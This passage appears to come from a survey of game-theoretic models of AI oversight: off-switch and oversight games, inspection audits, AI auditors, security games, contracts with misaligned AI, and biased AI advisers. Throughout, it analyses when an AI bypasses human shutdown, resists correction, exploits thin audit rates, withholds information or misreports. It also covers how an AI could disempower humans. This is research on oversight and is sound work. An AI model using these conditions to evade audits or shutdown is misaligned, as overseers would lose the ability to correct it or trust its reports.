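The human in these examples benefits when the AI bypasses them, but Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about, so maximising it is not always desirable. They also show that giving the human more information can lower the payoff if the human ignores what they could infer from the AI's decision to wait. An AI could then have a reason to keep the human less informed. They leave open how often such situations arise in practice.

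### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game has one round, but an AI agent may take hundreds of actions. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a Markov game built around an existing agent whose policy stays fixed. At each step, that policy proposes an action. The AI player, a control layer, chooses to "play" or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". If the AI asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead. Safety depends on the AI's willingness to ask, because the human cannot override an AI that plays.

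Their first theorem requires the game to be a potential game. This means that one function $\Phi$ tracks both players' incentives: whenever a player changes its own policy, its value changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$. Each player's value then has the form

$$V^{\text{AI}} = \Phi(\pi_{\text{AI}}, \pi_{\text{H}}) + D^{\text{AI}}(\pi_{\text{H}}), \qquad V^{\text{H}} = \Phi(\pi_{\text{AI}}, \pi_{\text{H}}) + D^{\text{H}}(\pi_{\text{AI}}),$$

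where $\pi$ stands for a policy and the extra term $D$ depends only on the other player's policy. Common-payoff games always qualify, with the shared value as $\Phi$ and no extra terms.

The theorem also requires that $D^{\text{H}}$ not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing, which rules out a human who benefits from the questions themselves. Under these conditions, if the AI gains by playing instead of asking in some state, the switch cannot harm the human. This is because the AI's gain equals the rise in $\Phi$, and the human gains the same amount plus any rise in $D^{\text{H}}$.

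The potential condition is demanding, and it fails for the delegate agent that an overseer has most reason to worry about. One tests a two-by-two game by going round its four cells, changing one player's choice at a time, and adding up the changes in that player's payoff. A potential exists only if the total is 0. In the first delegate game, where the agent always gains by diverting, the total is 1 + 3 − 1 + 3 = 6. The agent's own changes cancel, so no rescaling of the payoffs can bring the total to 0. In the second, where the agent prefers to cooperate when trusted, the total is −1 + 3 − 1 + 3 = 4, and tripling the agent's payoffs makes it 0.

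The second theorem assumes that both players receive the same reward, which penalises unsafe actions, questions and oversight. If some pair of policies avoids all unsafe actions, at least one such pair does so with the least possible oversight, and neither player can reduce the penalty further on its own without making the pair unsafe. Overman and Bayati also show that if each correction lowers long-run value on the agent's original task by at most $\varepsilon$, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

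The same game also has an unsafe equilibrium. If the human always trusts, asking carries a penalty and changes nothing, and if the AI never asks, overseeing is pointless too. "Always play, always trust" is therefore an equilibrium even if the AI's actions will lead to disaster. Simple learning methods converge to some equilibrium in potential games, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will be the safe one. The two learners in the first section's common-payoff game, for example, ended up with 4 each instead of 10.

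Learning did find safe policies in Overman and Bayati's experiments. In the first, on a 10-by-12 grid, the agent had learned an efficient route to a goal before the researchers placed lava across it in three places. The simulated human could recognise danger but did not know where the goal was, so its corrections were random safe moves. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training rounds, and the intervention rate fell from about 50% to 28.2%. The high initial intervention rate probably helped, because it let each player learn that asking or overseeing made a difference.

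The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email or payment services and the user's instructions leave out something important. Two separately fine-tuned copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the AI and the human. Over ten runs, the average reward on 30 held-out scenarios rose from about −20 to 8.4.

| Type of step | AI asks | "Human" oversees |
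|---|---|---|
| Risky | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe | 3.9% | 2.7% |

These are good results for coordination, but the experiment did not include a real person, and both models trained on the same reward. The designers also decided in advance which steps were risky and how large the penalties would be. An operator would have to specify both correctly before the theorems or the training could help.

### A request for help that the human ignores

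Both players in the Oversight Game have full information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the AI's choice between playing and asking and the human's choice between trusting and overseeing, but only the human knows how much each outcome matters, and only the AI knows how good its proposal is.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf, although its sensors show that the shelf is about to collapse. To an operator who cares about safety, the retrieval is worth −840 on a damaged shelf and 430 on a sound one. The operator cannot see the damage and thinks there is a 30% chance of it, so the retrieval seems to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the operator is of this type and a 50% chance that the operator would want the retrieval anyway. Asking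 carries a penalty of 100, and overseeing carries none.

If the operator understands that the robot asks only when the shelf is broken, the robot should ask, because its expected gain is 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320. Asking would be worthwhile even if the chance that the operator is safety-minded were only 12%.

But if the operator treats the question as routine and decides from the original 30% estimate, the retrieval still looks worth 49, so the operator would let it go ahead. The robot predicts that asking would lose 100 without changing the decision, so it doesn't ask, and it brings down the shelf. An operator who reasons this way would intervene only if the initial estimate of danger were above 430/1270, or about 34%. The harm is avoidable, since both sides want to prevent it and the robot knows about it.

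Over repeated rounds, the operator may learn from accidents. The robot can also ask every time the shelf is broken, even though the operator will ignore the first request, so that the operator takes later requests seriously. Tong finds that this works better than never asking if the operator is likely enough to be safety-minded, but does not work out the best policy. In practice, requests should be rare and informative, because people tend to approve routine ones without much thought.

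### Several AI agents under one overseer

Agrawal and colleagues ask whether agents that would each defer on their own still defer when they are in a group. They call a group corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and, in every equilibrium where no agent randomises, each agent likes waiting at least as much as its other options. The group is incorrigible if, in some equilibrium, an agent strictly prefers acting or switching itself off to waiting.

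In the paper's example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a manager can stop either one. The true payoff is the same for everyone, but the agents disagree about what it is. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if run alone and the other's to be worth −0.48, both with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, the payoff is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The manager knows the true values but makes mistakes, with $\beta = 1$.

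If the second agent switches off, the first expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. The same is true with the roles reversed. The next table shows what each agent expects when both are active, with the first agent's expectation listed first. It leaves out switching off because that is always worse than waiting here.

| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
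| First agent launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents wait, the first can gain by launching, and the second then does better by launching too. Both launching is the only pure-strategy equilibrium, and both agents expect less from it than they would if both waited. Each sees a risk that the manager will run only the other's campaign, so their disagreement about facts has the same effect here as a conflict of interest.

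Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the value of two agents' actions together is the sum of the actions' separate values, a group is corrigible exactly when each of its members is. The other agent's choice then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so it cannot change which option is best.

Otherwise, an agent must consider its marginal contribution, which is the value of both actions together minus the value of the other agent's action alone. For normally distributed beliefs, the earlier threshold applies to this difference. If the second campaign is running, the first agent expects to contribute 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384. The variance is 0.32, so the threshold is 0.16, and the agent launches because its expected contribution is higher.

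If the manager never made mistakes, waiting would always be at least as good as acting, whatever the other agent did. The failure therefore requires both human error and interaction between the campaigns. In the model, the agents decide simultaneously and cannot communicate. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that talking or moving in turn might help, though agents could also use communication to mislead each other.

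### If the AI's payoff departs from the human's

So far the AI has cared only about the human's payoff. Suppose the robot in the first example also receives a private bonus $b$ whenever the action goes ahead. Acting is worth $2 + b$ and waiting for a human who never errs is worth $0.6(10 + b) = 6 + 0.6b$, so the robot waits as long as $b$ is below 10. In general, it waits if the bonus is smaller than the average harm of the actions the human would stop. If the human errs 10% of the time, the limit falls to about 7. At an error rate of 40%, any positive bonus makes the robot bypass the human.

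*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) finds a similar limit in a simulated world where an AI "child" can disable the "mother" that supervises it. The child leaves the mother on only if its reward for care is at least about 82% of the reward it gets from its own activity. The reward for care would therefore have to grow with the reward the AI gets from its other activities.

The other results vary in how well they hold up:

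- In the file-deletion game, a bonus of more than 5 for running code would make the AI run modern code without asking too. With a smaller bonus its behaviour doesn't change, so a human who sees it bypass the switch for legacy code cannot tell whether it has a private motive.
- Tong's robot would stop asking about broken shelves if it gained more than 640 from completing a retrieval. An operator who trusted the protocol would then take its silence as a sign that the shelf was sound.
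- The additive result for groups survives private bonuses, in the sense that each agent still decides as it would alone. But a bonus of 0.05 for launching would make either advertising agent bypass the manager even when alone.

Overman and Bayati offer two bounds for their game. If the AI's and the human's values never differ by more than $\delta$, the human gains from any switch to autonomy that raises the AI's value by more than $2\delta$. If each player's reward at every step is instead a shared amount plus a private part of at most $\kappa$, a switch that benefits the AI lowers the human's value by at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. The second bound grows quickly in long tasks. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the penalty for one question in the grid experiment, and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 40, close to the penalty of 50 for entering lava. The training may still work well in such cases, and it reached zero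 violations when the researchers gave the players different penalties, but the guarantee is very weak.

An AI with a settled goal of its own has no such reason to defer. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so.

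### Objections and replies

A programming mistake can also make the off-switch result fail. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in the AI's model of possible reward functions can remove its incentive to obey shutdown commands. If the programmers in the first example had overlooked the possibility that $U$ is −10, the robot would be certain that the action was good. It would treat any attempt to stop it as a human mistake, although the human would have good reason to stop it 40% of the time. Carey would prefer a system whose obedience depends on much less, such as one small verified module.

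Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, reply that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. Their own criticism is that even a correct implementation depends on a single round of play, a rational human and free feedback, and that small changes to any of these can produce an AI that resists correction. They still see some value in nearly corrigible behaviour, because it may prevent the worst outcomes. The first example supports this to some extent: when an action might cause enormous harm, the robot has a large incentive to wait even for an unreliable human.

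A patient AI that can learn about the human's preferences in another way may disable the switch, gather the information, and only then decide what to do. The one-round game leaves out this option. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits the point to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and concludes that deference depends on which sources of information the AI has.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether uncertainty about human preferences leads an AI to defer. First, the AI might not value learning. The proof that free information never hurts assumes that the AI maximises expected utility, and the result fails for some other decision rules, including certain forms of risk aversion. Second, even an AI that values learning might doubt that the human's response will reveal what the human really prefers. Designers could address the first problem by building an expected-utility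 maximiser, if they knew how to do that reliably. The second is harder to address because people's responses often do fail to reveal their preferences.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the human may not have a utility function $U$ for the AI to learn. If some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them, then $U$ does not exist. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) accepts that preferences can be incomplete and includes such preferences in an assistance game with shutdown instructions. Under its criterion for a good design, the AI never blocks a shutdown the human wants or causes one the human doesn't want.

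Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds deference into the AI's goals instead of deriving it from uncertainty. The AI has five utility functions, including ones for deference, keeping the off switch accessible, and telling the truth. Task reward comes last, with so little weight that no amount of it can outweigh the others. Nayebi claims to prove that this agent is corrigible in the partially observable game, including versions with many steps. An AI that is 99% confident still defers, which removes the weakness shown in the table of error rates. But designers still have to make a trained system hold these priorities, and the proofs don't show how because they assume an agent that already has them.

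## Audits, penalties and bargains when the AI gains by breaking the rules

The AI systems in the previous section mostly deferred because they shared the human's goal. If an agent gains by breaking a rule, its overseer can look for violations and punish them, or offer the agent a deal that leaves it better off keeping the rule.

The standard model of checking and punishing is the inspection game. An agent chooses whether to comply with a rule or violate it, and at the same time an overseer chooses whether to audit. The agent gains 1 from a violation the overseer misses and loses 4 from one the overseer catches. An audit always detects a violation and prevents the harm. The overseer loses 1 by auditing and 5 by missing a violation.

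| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits | −1, 0 | −1, −4 |
| Overseer does not audit | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |

No cell is stable. If the agent complies, the overseer does better by 1 if it doesn't audit. Without an audit, the agent gains by violating, but violations make auditing worthwhile, and an audit makes compliance the agent's better choice. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise, and each side's probability makes the other indifferent. If the overseer audits with probability $a$, the agent expects $(1-a) - 4a = 1 - 5a$ from violating and 0 from complying, so $a$ must be 1/5. If the agent violates with probability $v$, the overseer loses $5v$ on average by not auditing and 1 by auditing, so $v$ must also be 1/5.

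The overseer loses 1 on average. It could do equally well by auditing every time, because −1 is its security value.

### The paradox of penalties

If the penalty rises from 4 to 9, the agent expects $1 - 10a$ from violating, so the audit rate falls to 1/10. The violation rate stays at 1/5 because it depends only on the overseer's payoffs, which have not changed. Missed violations rise from 16% of all cases to 18%, and the extra harm exactly cancels what the overseer saves on audits.

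Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, credit the argument to George Tsebelis and contrast it with Gary Becker's economic model of crime from 1968. Becker treated the chance of detection as fixed, in which case a heavier penalty obviously deters. But inspectors also respond to incentives, and they have less reason to inspect when they expect the penalty to do the work. In general,

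$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{k}{r}, \qquad \text{audit rate} = \frac{g}{p},$$

where $k$ is the cost of an inspection, $r$ the inspector's reward for finding a violation, $g$ the gain from violating and $p$ the punishment. The offender keeps the gain in this notation, so $p$ is 5 in the first game and 10 in the second. To reduce violations, the overseer has to change its own side of the game. If audits cost 0.5 instead of 1, for example, the violation rate halves to 10%.

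### What people do in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction at the University of Leipzig. Their 196 participants earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds as potential thieves or as inspectors. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector paid 5 points to check one person and received 10 for finding a theft. The fine was 6 points for half the rounds and 25 for the other half, with the order reversed in a second experiment. In equilibrium, the higher fine should cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave thefts at 50%.

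The higher fine reduced both inspections and thefts, but it affected thefts more strongly. Compared with the theory's predictions, people inspected more and stole less under the high fine, and inspected less and stole more under the low fine. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people do not reason as strategically as the theory assumes. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, adds that people learn only slowly in this situation, though that paper also has 196 participants, apparently the same ones.

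Likewise, the theory predicts that paying inspectors more will reduce crime without increasing inspections. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this with 200 people. Crime fell as predicted, but inspections also rose. In both cases, people responded to their own incentives as well as their opponent's.

It isn't obvious which way an AI agent would differ from people. A system trained for a long time against an adaptive auditor might come closer to equilibrium than people do in 30 rounds. Heavier penalties would then achieve less than they do with people.

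### The value of commitment

The paradox depends on the overseer deciding each time whether an audit is worthwhile. Suppose it can instead commit to auditing one time in five, and the agent knows this. The agent's expected payoff is then 0 whether or not it complies. If it complies when indifferent, the overseer's expected loss falls from 1 to 0.2. The overseer audits as often as before, so the whole gain comes from the change in the agent's behaviour.

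Relying on an indifferent agent to comply is risky, though. It could instead always violate, and the overseer would then lose 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2. Auditing 21% of the time makes the agent prefer to comply, and the overseer loses only 0.01 more than if the indifferent agent had complied.

| Penalty if caught | Audit rate | Violations without commitment | Overseer's loss without commitment | Overseer's loss with commitment |
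|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 10% | 20% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 1% | 20% | 1 | 0.01 |

With commitment, a heavier penalty does help, because the overseer can deter the agent with fewer audits.

Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2019) note in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games* that a leader in a general-sum game can get more by committing to a mixed strategy than in any Nash equilibrium, as the leader did in the stay/exit example. An overseer who treated the inspection game as zero-sum would audit every time, lose 1, and see no reason to commit to auditing less often.

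### Can an overseer bind itself, and can it punish an AI?

If the policy works, the agent complies and every audit finds nothing. The overseer could then save 1 by skipping the next audit, but an agent that expects this will break the rules. A company makes the same mistake when it cuts its audit budget after a year in which audits found nothing.

An overseer who cannot commit to auditing can let a random process that it cannot override select the audits, or it can delegate the monitoring. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites economic research in which a principal who cannot commit hands the monitoring to a supervisor with separate rewards. This can restore commitment, but it also gives the supervisor and the supervised a chance to collude. The paper also cites David Rahman's result that a principal can keep a monitor honest by occasionally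 arranging a violation to see whether the monitor reports it.

Deterrence also requires the agent to know the policy, or at least not to underestimate the audit rate. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) concede that no adversary is likely to observe a whole auditing policy. They treat full observation as a cautious assumption, since a policy that withstands an informed adversary should also withstand a less informed one. That is reasonable when the defender is hiding something, but a less informed agent can be harder to deter. An agent that believes the audit rate is 10% will break the rules even if the true rate is 21%. The overseer should therefore want the agent to know the rate, though not which actions it will check. The overseer can also allow a margin for error. Auditing 45% of the time lowers its payoff by 0.45 and still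 deters an agent that thinks the audit rate is half the true one.

Whether a penalty affects an AI system depends on when the overseer applies it. Agarwal and colleagues call a behaviour "incentivized" if a training signal makes it more likely, without claiming that the model thinks about rewards. A penalty during training changes the model's weights, so it can alter the behaviour of a model that never anticipates it. But the auditor can penalise only the violations it catches, so training may favour undetected violations as well as compliance.

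Punishing a deployed model with fixed weights deters it only if it foresees the punishment and cares about it. An agent that mainly wants a high score, as many agents in METR's incidents seemed to, may care about losing the score. The threat of shutdown or retraining might deter an agent with longer-term aims, but only if the agent expects to avoid that outcome by complying.

In the inspection game, the audit rate needed to deter a violation depends on the size of the penalty relative to the agent's gain. If the overseer can only cancel the gain, the penalty is 0, so the overseer has to audit every time and gains nothing from committing to an audit rate in advance. If a violation would gain the agent 1,000, perhaps by putting the agent beyond anyone's control, a penalty of 4 deters it only when the audit rate exceeds 99.6%. Penalties therefore work much better against small, repeated violations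 than against a single large one.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

In practice, the auditor may be another AI model that needs an incentive to audit. Agarwal and colleagues model a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to challenge each answer. The human in charge, called the principal, sets the rewards for both.

The solver receives $r_A$ unless an audit finds its answer bad, in which case it receives $r_M$. It also gains an extra $\Omega$ from a bad answer, because ordinary training can reward plausible guesses. The auditor earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ for exposing a bad answer, pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for each audit and loses $r_{\text{fp}}$ for challenging a good answer. In equilibrium,

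$$P(\text{good answer}) = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}, \qquad P(\text{audit}) = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}.$$

With $\Omega = 1$, $r_A - r_M = 5$, $r_{\text{catch}} = 5$, $r_{\text{audit}} = 1$ and $r_{\text{fp}} = 0$, this gives the same rates as the first inspection game, with 80% good answers and 20% audits. But the principal can now choose the auditor's rewards. Raising $r_{\text{catch}}$ to 20 increases the share of good answers to 95%. Fining the auditor 1 for each false alarm instead reduces the share from 80% to 67%.

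If audits make mistakes, the audit rate has to rise. The increase depends on the gap between the share of audited bad answers that are flagged and the share of audited good answers that are flagged. If those shares are 70% and 20%, the required rate is double what it would be with error-free audits.

Systems that learn by trial and error may never settle at this equilibrium, and the principal would prefer good answers with no audits. Good answers without audits cannot be an equilibrium as long as the solver gains anything extra from bad answers, so Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards during training to keep the two models near that outcome.

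In the experiment, the solver and the auditor were both copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small language model for programming. The solver wrote a program or abstained. The auditor then wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or abstained. The principal valued a correct, unchallenged program at 1, a caught error at 0.5, an abstention at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and an undetected error at −1. After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller picked one of eight reward schemes for the next round, favouring those that had recently produced high values.

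At the start, 61.9% of the solver's outputs on held-out tasks were incorrect programs. This fell to 28.6% with changing rewards but stayed close to 60% in three comparison runs, two with fixed rewards and one that trained only the solver. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the rate was 56.75% with changing rewards and 84% with the better-documented of the two fixed-reward schemes.

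Much of the improvement came from abstaining. When the researchers forced the solver to answer every held-out task, it failed 86% of those it would have skipped and 58% overall, so it was skipping tasks it was more likely to fail. But on LiveCodeBench it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems than the fixed-reward model, and the principal's value was lower than with the original, untrained model. Simply rewarding abstention does not solve the problem, since a solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining skipped all 400 LiveCodeBench problems.

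The most instructive run used the default scheme throughout. Partway through training, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time and errors went undetected. Agarwal and colleagues see this as a real instance of the inspection game's problem, in which a solver that looks more reliable removes the auditor's reason to check. That may be part of the explanation, but the solver was still wrong in about 60% of held-out samples at the end of the run, so there were still many errors to catch. The default scheme also deducted 2 points from the auditor for an invalid test and awarded only 1 for catching a bug, which could make abstaining attractive whatever the solver did.

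It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. The controller used each of the eight schemes between 8 and 11 times, close to an even rotation, and ended with almost identical estimates of their values. Variety alone might explain the gain, and a run with randomly chosen schemes would help settle this. Each main result comes from a single training run.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a safeguard against a silent auditor, which their experiments did not test. A more expensive judge, such as a human, reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. Neither model knows in advance which unflagged answers will be reviewed, and both can be penalized for an error the auditor missed. With a perfect judge and the rewards above, random review alone deters the solver if it covers more than 20% of answers. If the auditor flags half of the bad answers and no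 good ones, and 5% of unflagged answers are reviewed, a bad answer has a 52.5% chance of reaching the judge, far more than is needed to deter the solver.

### Auditing many agents

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a principal who oversees many agents and commits to an audit rate for each type of claim they make. Their examples are people applying for benefits or credit, but the model could also describe AI agents that report on their own work. If the audit policy allows several equilibria, Das and colleagues assume the agents settle on the one worst for the principal.

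In a two-type example, half the agents deserve a payment of 1 and half deserve 2. An agent that falsely claims 2 pays a penalty of 4 if audited, and each audit costs the principal 1. If the principal audits high claims at rate $p$, an agent that deserves 1 expects $2 - 4p$ from lying and 1 from telling the truth, so lying pays less than the truth only when $p$ is above 25%. Just above that rate, everyone tells the truth and the principal gets almost 1.875. At exactly 25%, the agents may all lie and leave the principal with 0.25. No audit rate is exactly optimal, because any rate above 25% could be lowered slightly to save on audits while still keeping the agents truthful.

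Das and colleagues show that a principal can find a nearly optimal policy by checking a short list of candidates. The list's length grows with the square of the number of claim types. They also prove that heavier penalties and cheaper audits never hurt a principal who can commit to a policy. If the penalty doubles, the principal can save money by halving the audit rate without changing the agents' incentives. Under mild conditions on the penalties, the principal gains nothing more by adjusting the audit rates to the pattern of claims.

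A fixed audit budget adds another risk, because each claim is less likely to be audited as more agents make false claims. With 1,000 agents in the example, a budget of 250 audits or fewer allows an equilibrium in which everyone claims the higher payment. Each agent then faces at most a 25% chance of an audit, which is too low to make lying unprofitable. Doubling the penalty to 8 halves the critical budget to 125. The risk matters for AI agents because copies of one model may all start making the same false claim at once.

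### Security games and scarce reviewers

In a security game, a defender with a limited number of guards commits to a random pattern of protection, and an attacker observes the probabilities and picks one target. According to Kim and colleagues, the US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals Service and Los Angeles airport have all used security games to plan patrols. Kim and colleagues propose using these games to decide which training data to check, which kinds of model behaviour to evaluate and which models to trust with which tasks. The attacker could represent a malicious contributor or the worst failure that could occur.

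Suppose one reviewer can check either an AI system's medical answers or its code. An attack causes a loss of 6 in medicine or 2 in coding, unless the reviewer checks that area. If the reviewer checks medicine with probability $q$ and code otherwise, the expected loss is $6(1-q)$ from an attack on medicine and $2q$ from an attack on coding. At $q = 3/4$, the expected loss is 1.5 wherever the attacker strikes. Always checking medicine would allow a loss of 2, and checking each area half the time would allow an expected loss of 3.

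This calculation treats the game as zero-sum. The defender can do better than the zero-sum policy if it knows that the attacker gains 4 from a coding failure and only 1 from a medical one. The attacker prefers coding as long as $4q$ exceeds $1-q$, which is true for any $q$ above 20%. By checking medicine 21% of the time, the defender steers the attack to coding and loses only 0.42. But if the defender has misjudged the attacker and the attack targets medicine, the defender loses 4.74. The zero-sum policy loses more than a well-informed one but protects against this mistake.

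Kim and colleagues offer a research programme without experiments and acknowledge its gaps. Unlike an airport's terminals, the ways a language model can fail have never been fully listed, and some failures appear only when several models interact. The payoffs are also hard to estimate. Kim and colleagues focus on the people and institutions around AI systems, so they say less about a model that is itself the adversary.

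### Contracts with a misaligned AI

An overseer can also change an agent's payoffs by offering it something. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans and misaligned AI systems capable of long-term planning will by default face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best to disempower the other permanently, whatever the other does, even though conflict harms both. They propose giving such systems some of the rights that corporations already have, namely to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. They defend these rights as a way to keep humans safe, regardless of the AI's welfare, and expect that a right not to suffer needless harm would do little for human safety on its own.

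Trade could help in the first section's prisoner's dilemma, where each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do, while a lone attacker gets 5 and its victim 0. Suppose trade adds 3 to each side's payoff as long as neither attacks. Peace is then worth 6 to each side, more than the 5 from a surprise attack, so it becomes an equilibrium. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium too, because a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking. If the other side will stay peaceful with probability $p$, staying peaceful is worth $6p$ and attacking is worth $5p + (1-p)$, so peace requires each side to be more than 50% confident that the other won't attack. Salib and Goldstein hope to build this confidence through many small transactions. A later section covers repeated dilemmas.

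Contracts help because they make promises believable. In the first delegate game, the agent would have gained by binding itself to cooperate. A contract to pay damages of 2 for diverting would bind it, because it would then get 2 from cooperating and only 1 from diverting. The agent benefits from being open to a lawsuit, but only if it has assets to pay the damages. If the human promises a payment in return, the agent also needs a way to enforce that promise.

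A court can award damages only if it finds out about the breach. If diverting is hard to detect, the damages are just another penalty in an inspection game, and somebody still has to carry out the audits. Contracts may make auditing easier by giving each side evidence and a reason to keep records.

The objection from power is harder to answer. Human courts can bind an AI system only while it cannot safely ignore them. If a surprise attack were worth 20 to the AI instead of 5, trade would have to add more than 17 to its payoff from peace. Defenders of the proposal can reply that a more capable AI also has more to gain from trade, and that comparative advantage leaves room for exchange even with a partner who is worse at everything. But comparative advantage implies only that trading is better than leaving each other alone, not that it is better than taking the other side's resources or that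 people would earn enough from it to live on.

Property rights give an AI something to lose in a conflict, but they also give it assets it can spend on preparing for one. Humans also have trouble making credible promises, since a legislature that grants rights can withdraw them once the AI has done the work. An AI that expects this has less reason to keep the peace. Long-standing legal protections for corporations suggest that such commitments can last, though corporations have human owners who vote and lobby.

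Finally, a contract requires parties that persist until it is fulfilled. A developer may copy, retrain or replace a model before then, and it is unclear which of the resulting systems would owe damages or be motivated to pay them. Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns future systems with stable long-term goals, whereas an agent whose only goal is a high score on its current task has little use for property.

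## Advice and debate between parties with different interests

The audits in the previous section worked because an overseer could spend resources to find out whether an agent had broken a rule. Often an overseer has only the agent's own report. Game theorists call such a report cheap talk if nobody can check it and lying carries no penalty. In the off-switch models, messages could raise a payoff that both sides shared. When the two sides want different decisions, the listener also has to consider why the sender chose that message.

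### Why a biased adviser has to be vague

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an adviser who knows something that a listener needs for a decision affecting both of them. In the best-known version, the adviser sees a number $m$, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message to the listener, who then chooses a number $y$. The listener wants $y$ to equal $m$, while the adviser wants it to equal $m + b$, where the constant $b$ is the adviser's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between $y$ and their own ideal. For example, an AI agent might know what share of a computing budget a job needs and always want slightly more.

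Suppose the job needs 0.40 of the budget and the agent wants $b = 0.05$ more than the job needs. If the overseer took exact figures at face value, the agent would report 0.45. An overseer who expected this would subtract 0.05, so the agent would report 0.50, and the overseer would have to subtract more. Exact reports therefore cannot be part of an equilibrium.

Vague reports can, because a lie then moves the decision a long way, often further than the agent wants. Suppose the agent reports only which of several intervals contains $m$, and the overseer responds with the interval's midpoint. At a cut point $a_i$ between two intervals, the agent must be indifferent between the two messages, so its ideal $a_i + b$ has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. This gives

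$$a_{i+1} - a_i = (a_i - a_{i-1}) + 4b.$$

Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. With $N$ intervals, the extra lengths beyond the shortest interval add up to $2N(N-1)b$, which has to be less than 1 for the intervals to fit. When $b$ is 1/20, this total is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. Dividing the remaining 0.4 equally among the three intervals and adding the extra lengths gives 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, with cut points at 2/15 and 7/15.

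| Agent's message | What the job needs | What the overseer grants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

An agent whose job needs 0.40 would like to get 0.45. Saying "medium" gets it 0.30, and saying "high" gets it 0.733. Because 0.30 is closer to 0.45, the agent truthfully says "medium". Messages are least precise at the top of the range because the agent is always tempted to overstate its need.

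The next table shows how the bias affects the overseer's average squared error. The last column gives the error if the overseer lets the agent decide.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Error if the overseer decides | Error if the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |

With a bias of 1/4, the agent can convey nothing. Even with a small bias, there is always another equilibrium in which the overseer ignores every message and the agent has no reason to make its messages informative. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before the agent learns $m$, and that the overseer does better in that equilibrium as their preferences become more similar.

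An AI system's report can therefore look much more precise than it is. A figure with three decimal places may give the overseer no more information than "medium" would, and asking for more detail doesn't help, because the extra detail is cheap talk too. In every row of the table, the overseer would do better to let the agent decide. But letting the agent decide only works if the overseer knows the bias is small, which it cannot learn from the agent's reports.

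The model assumes that the adviser chooses its words only for their effect on the decision. Training might produce an AI system that reports honestly even when a lie would benefit it, and its reports would then contain more information than the model allows. The overseer would still need independent evidence that the system is honest.

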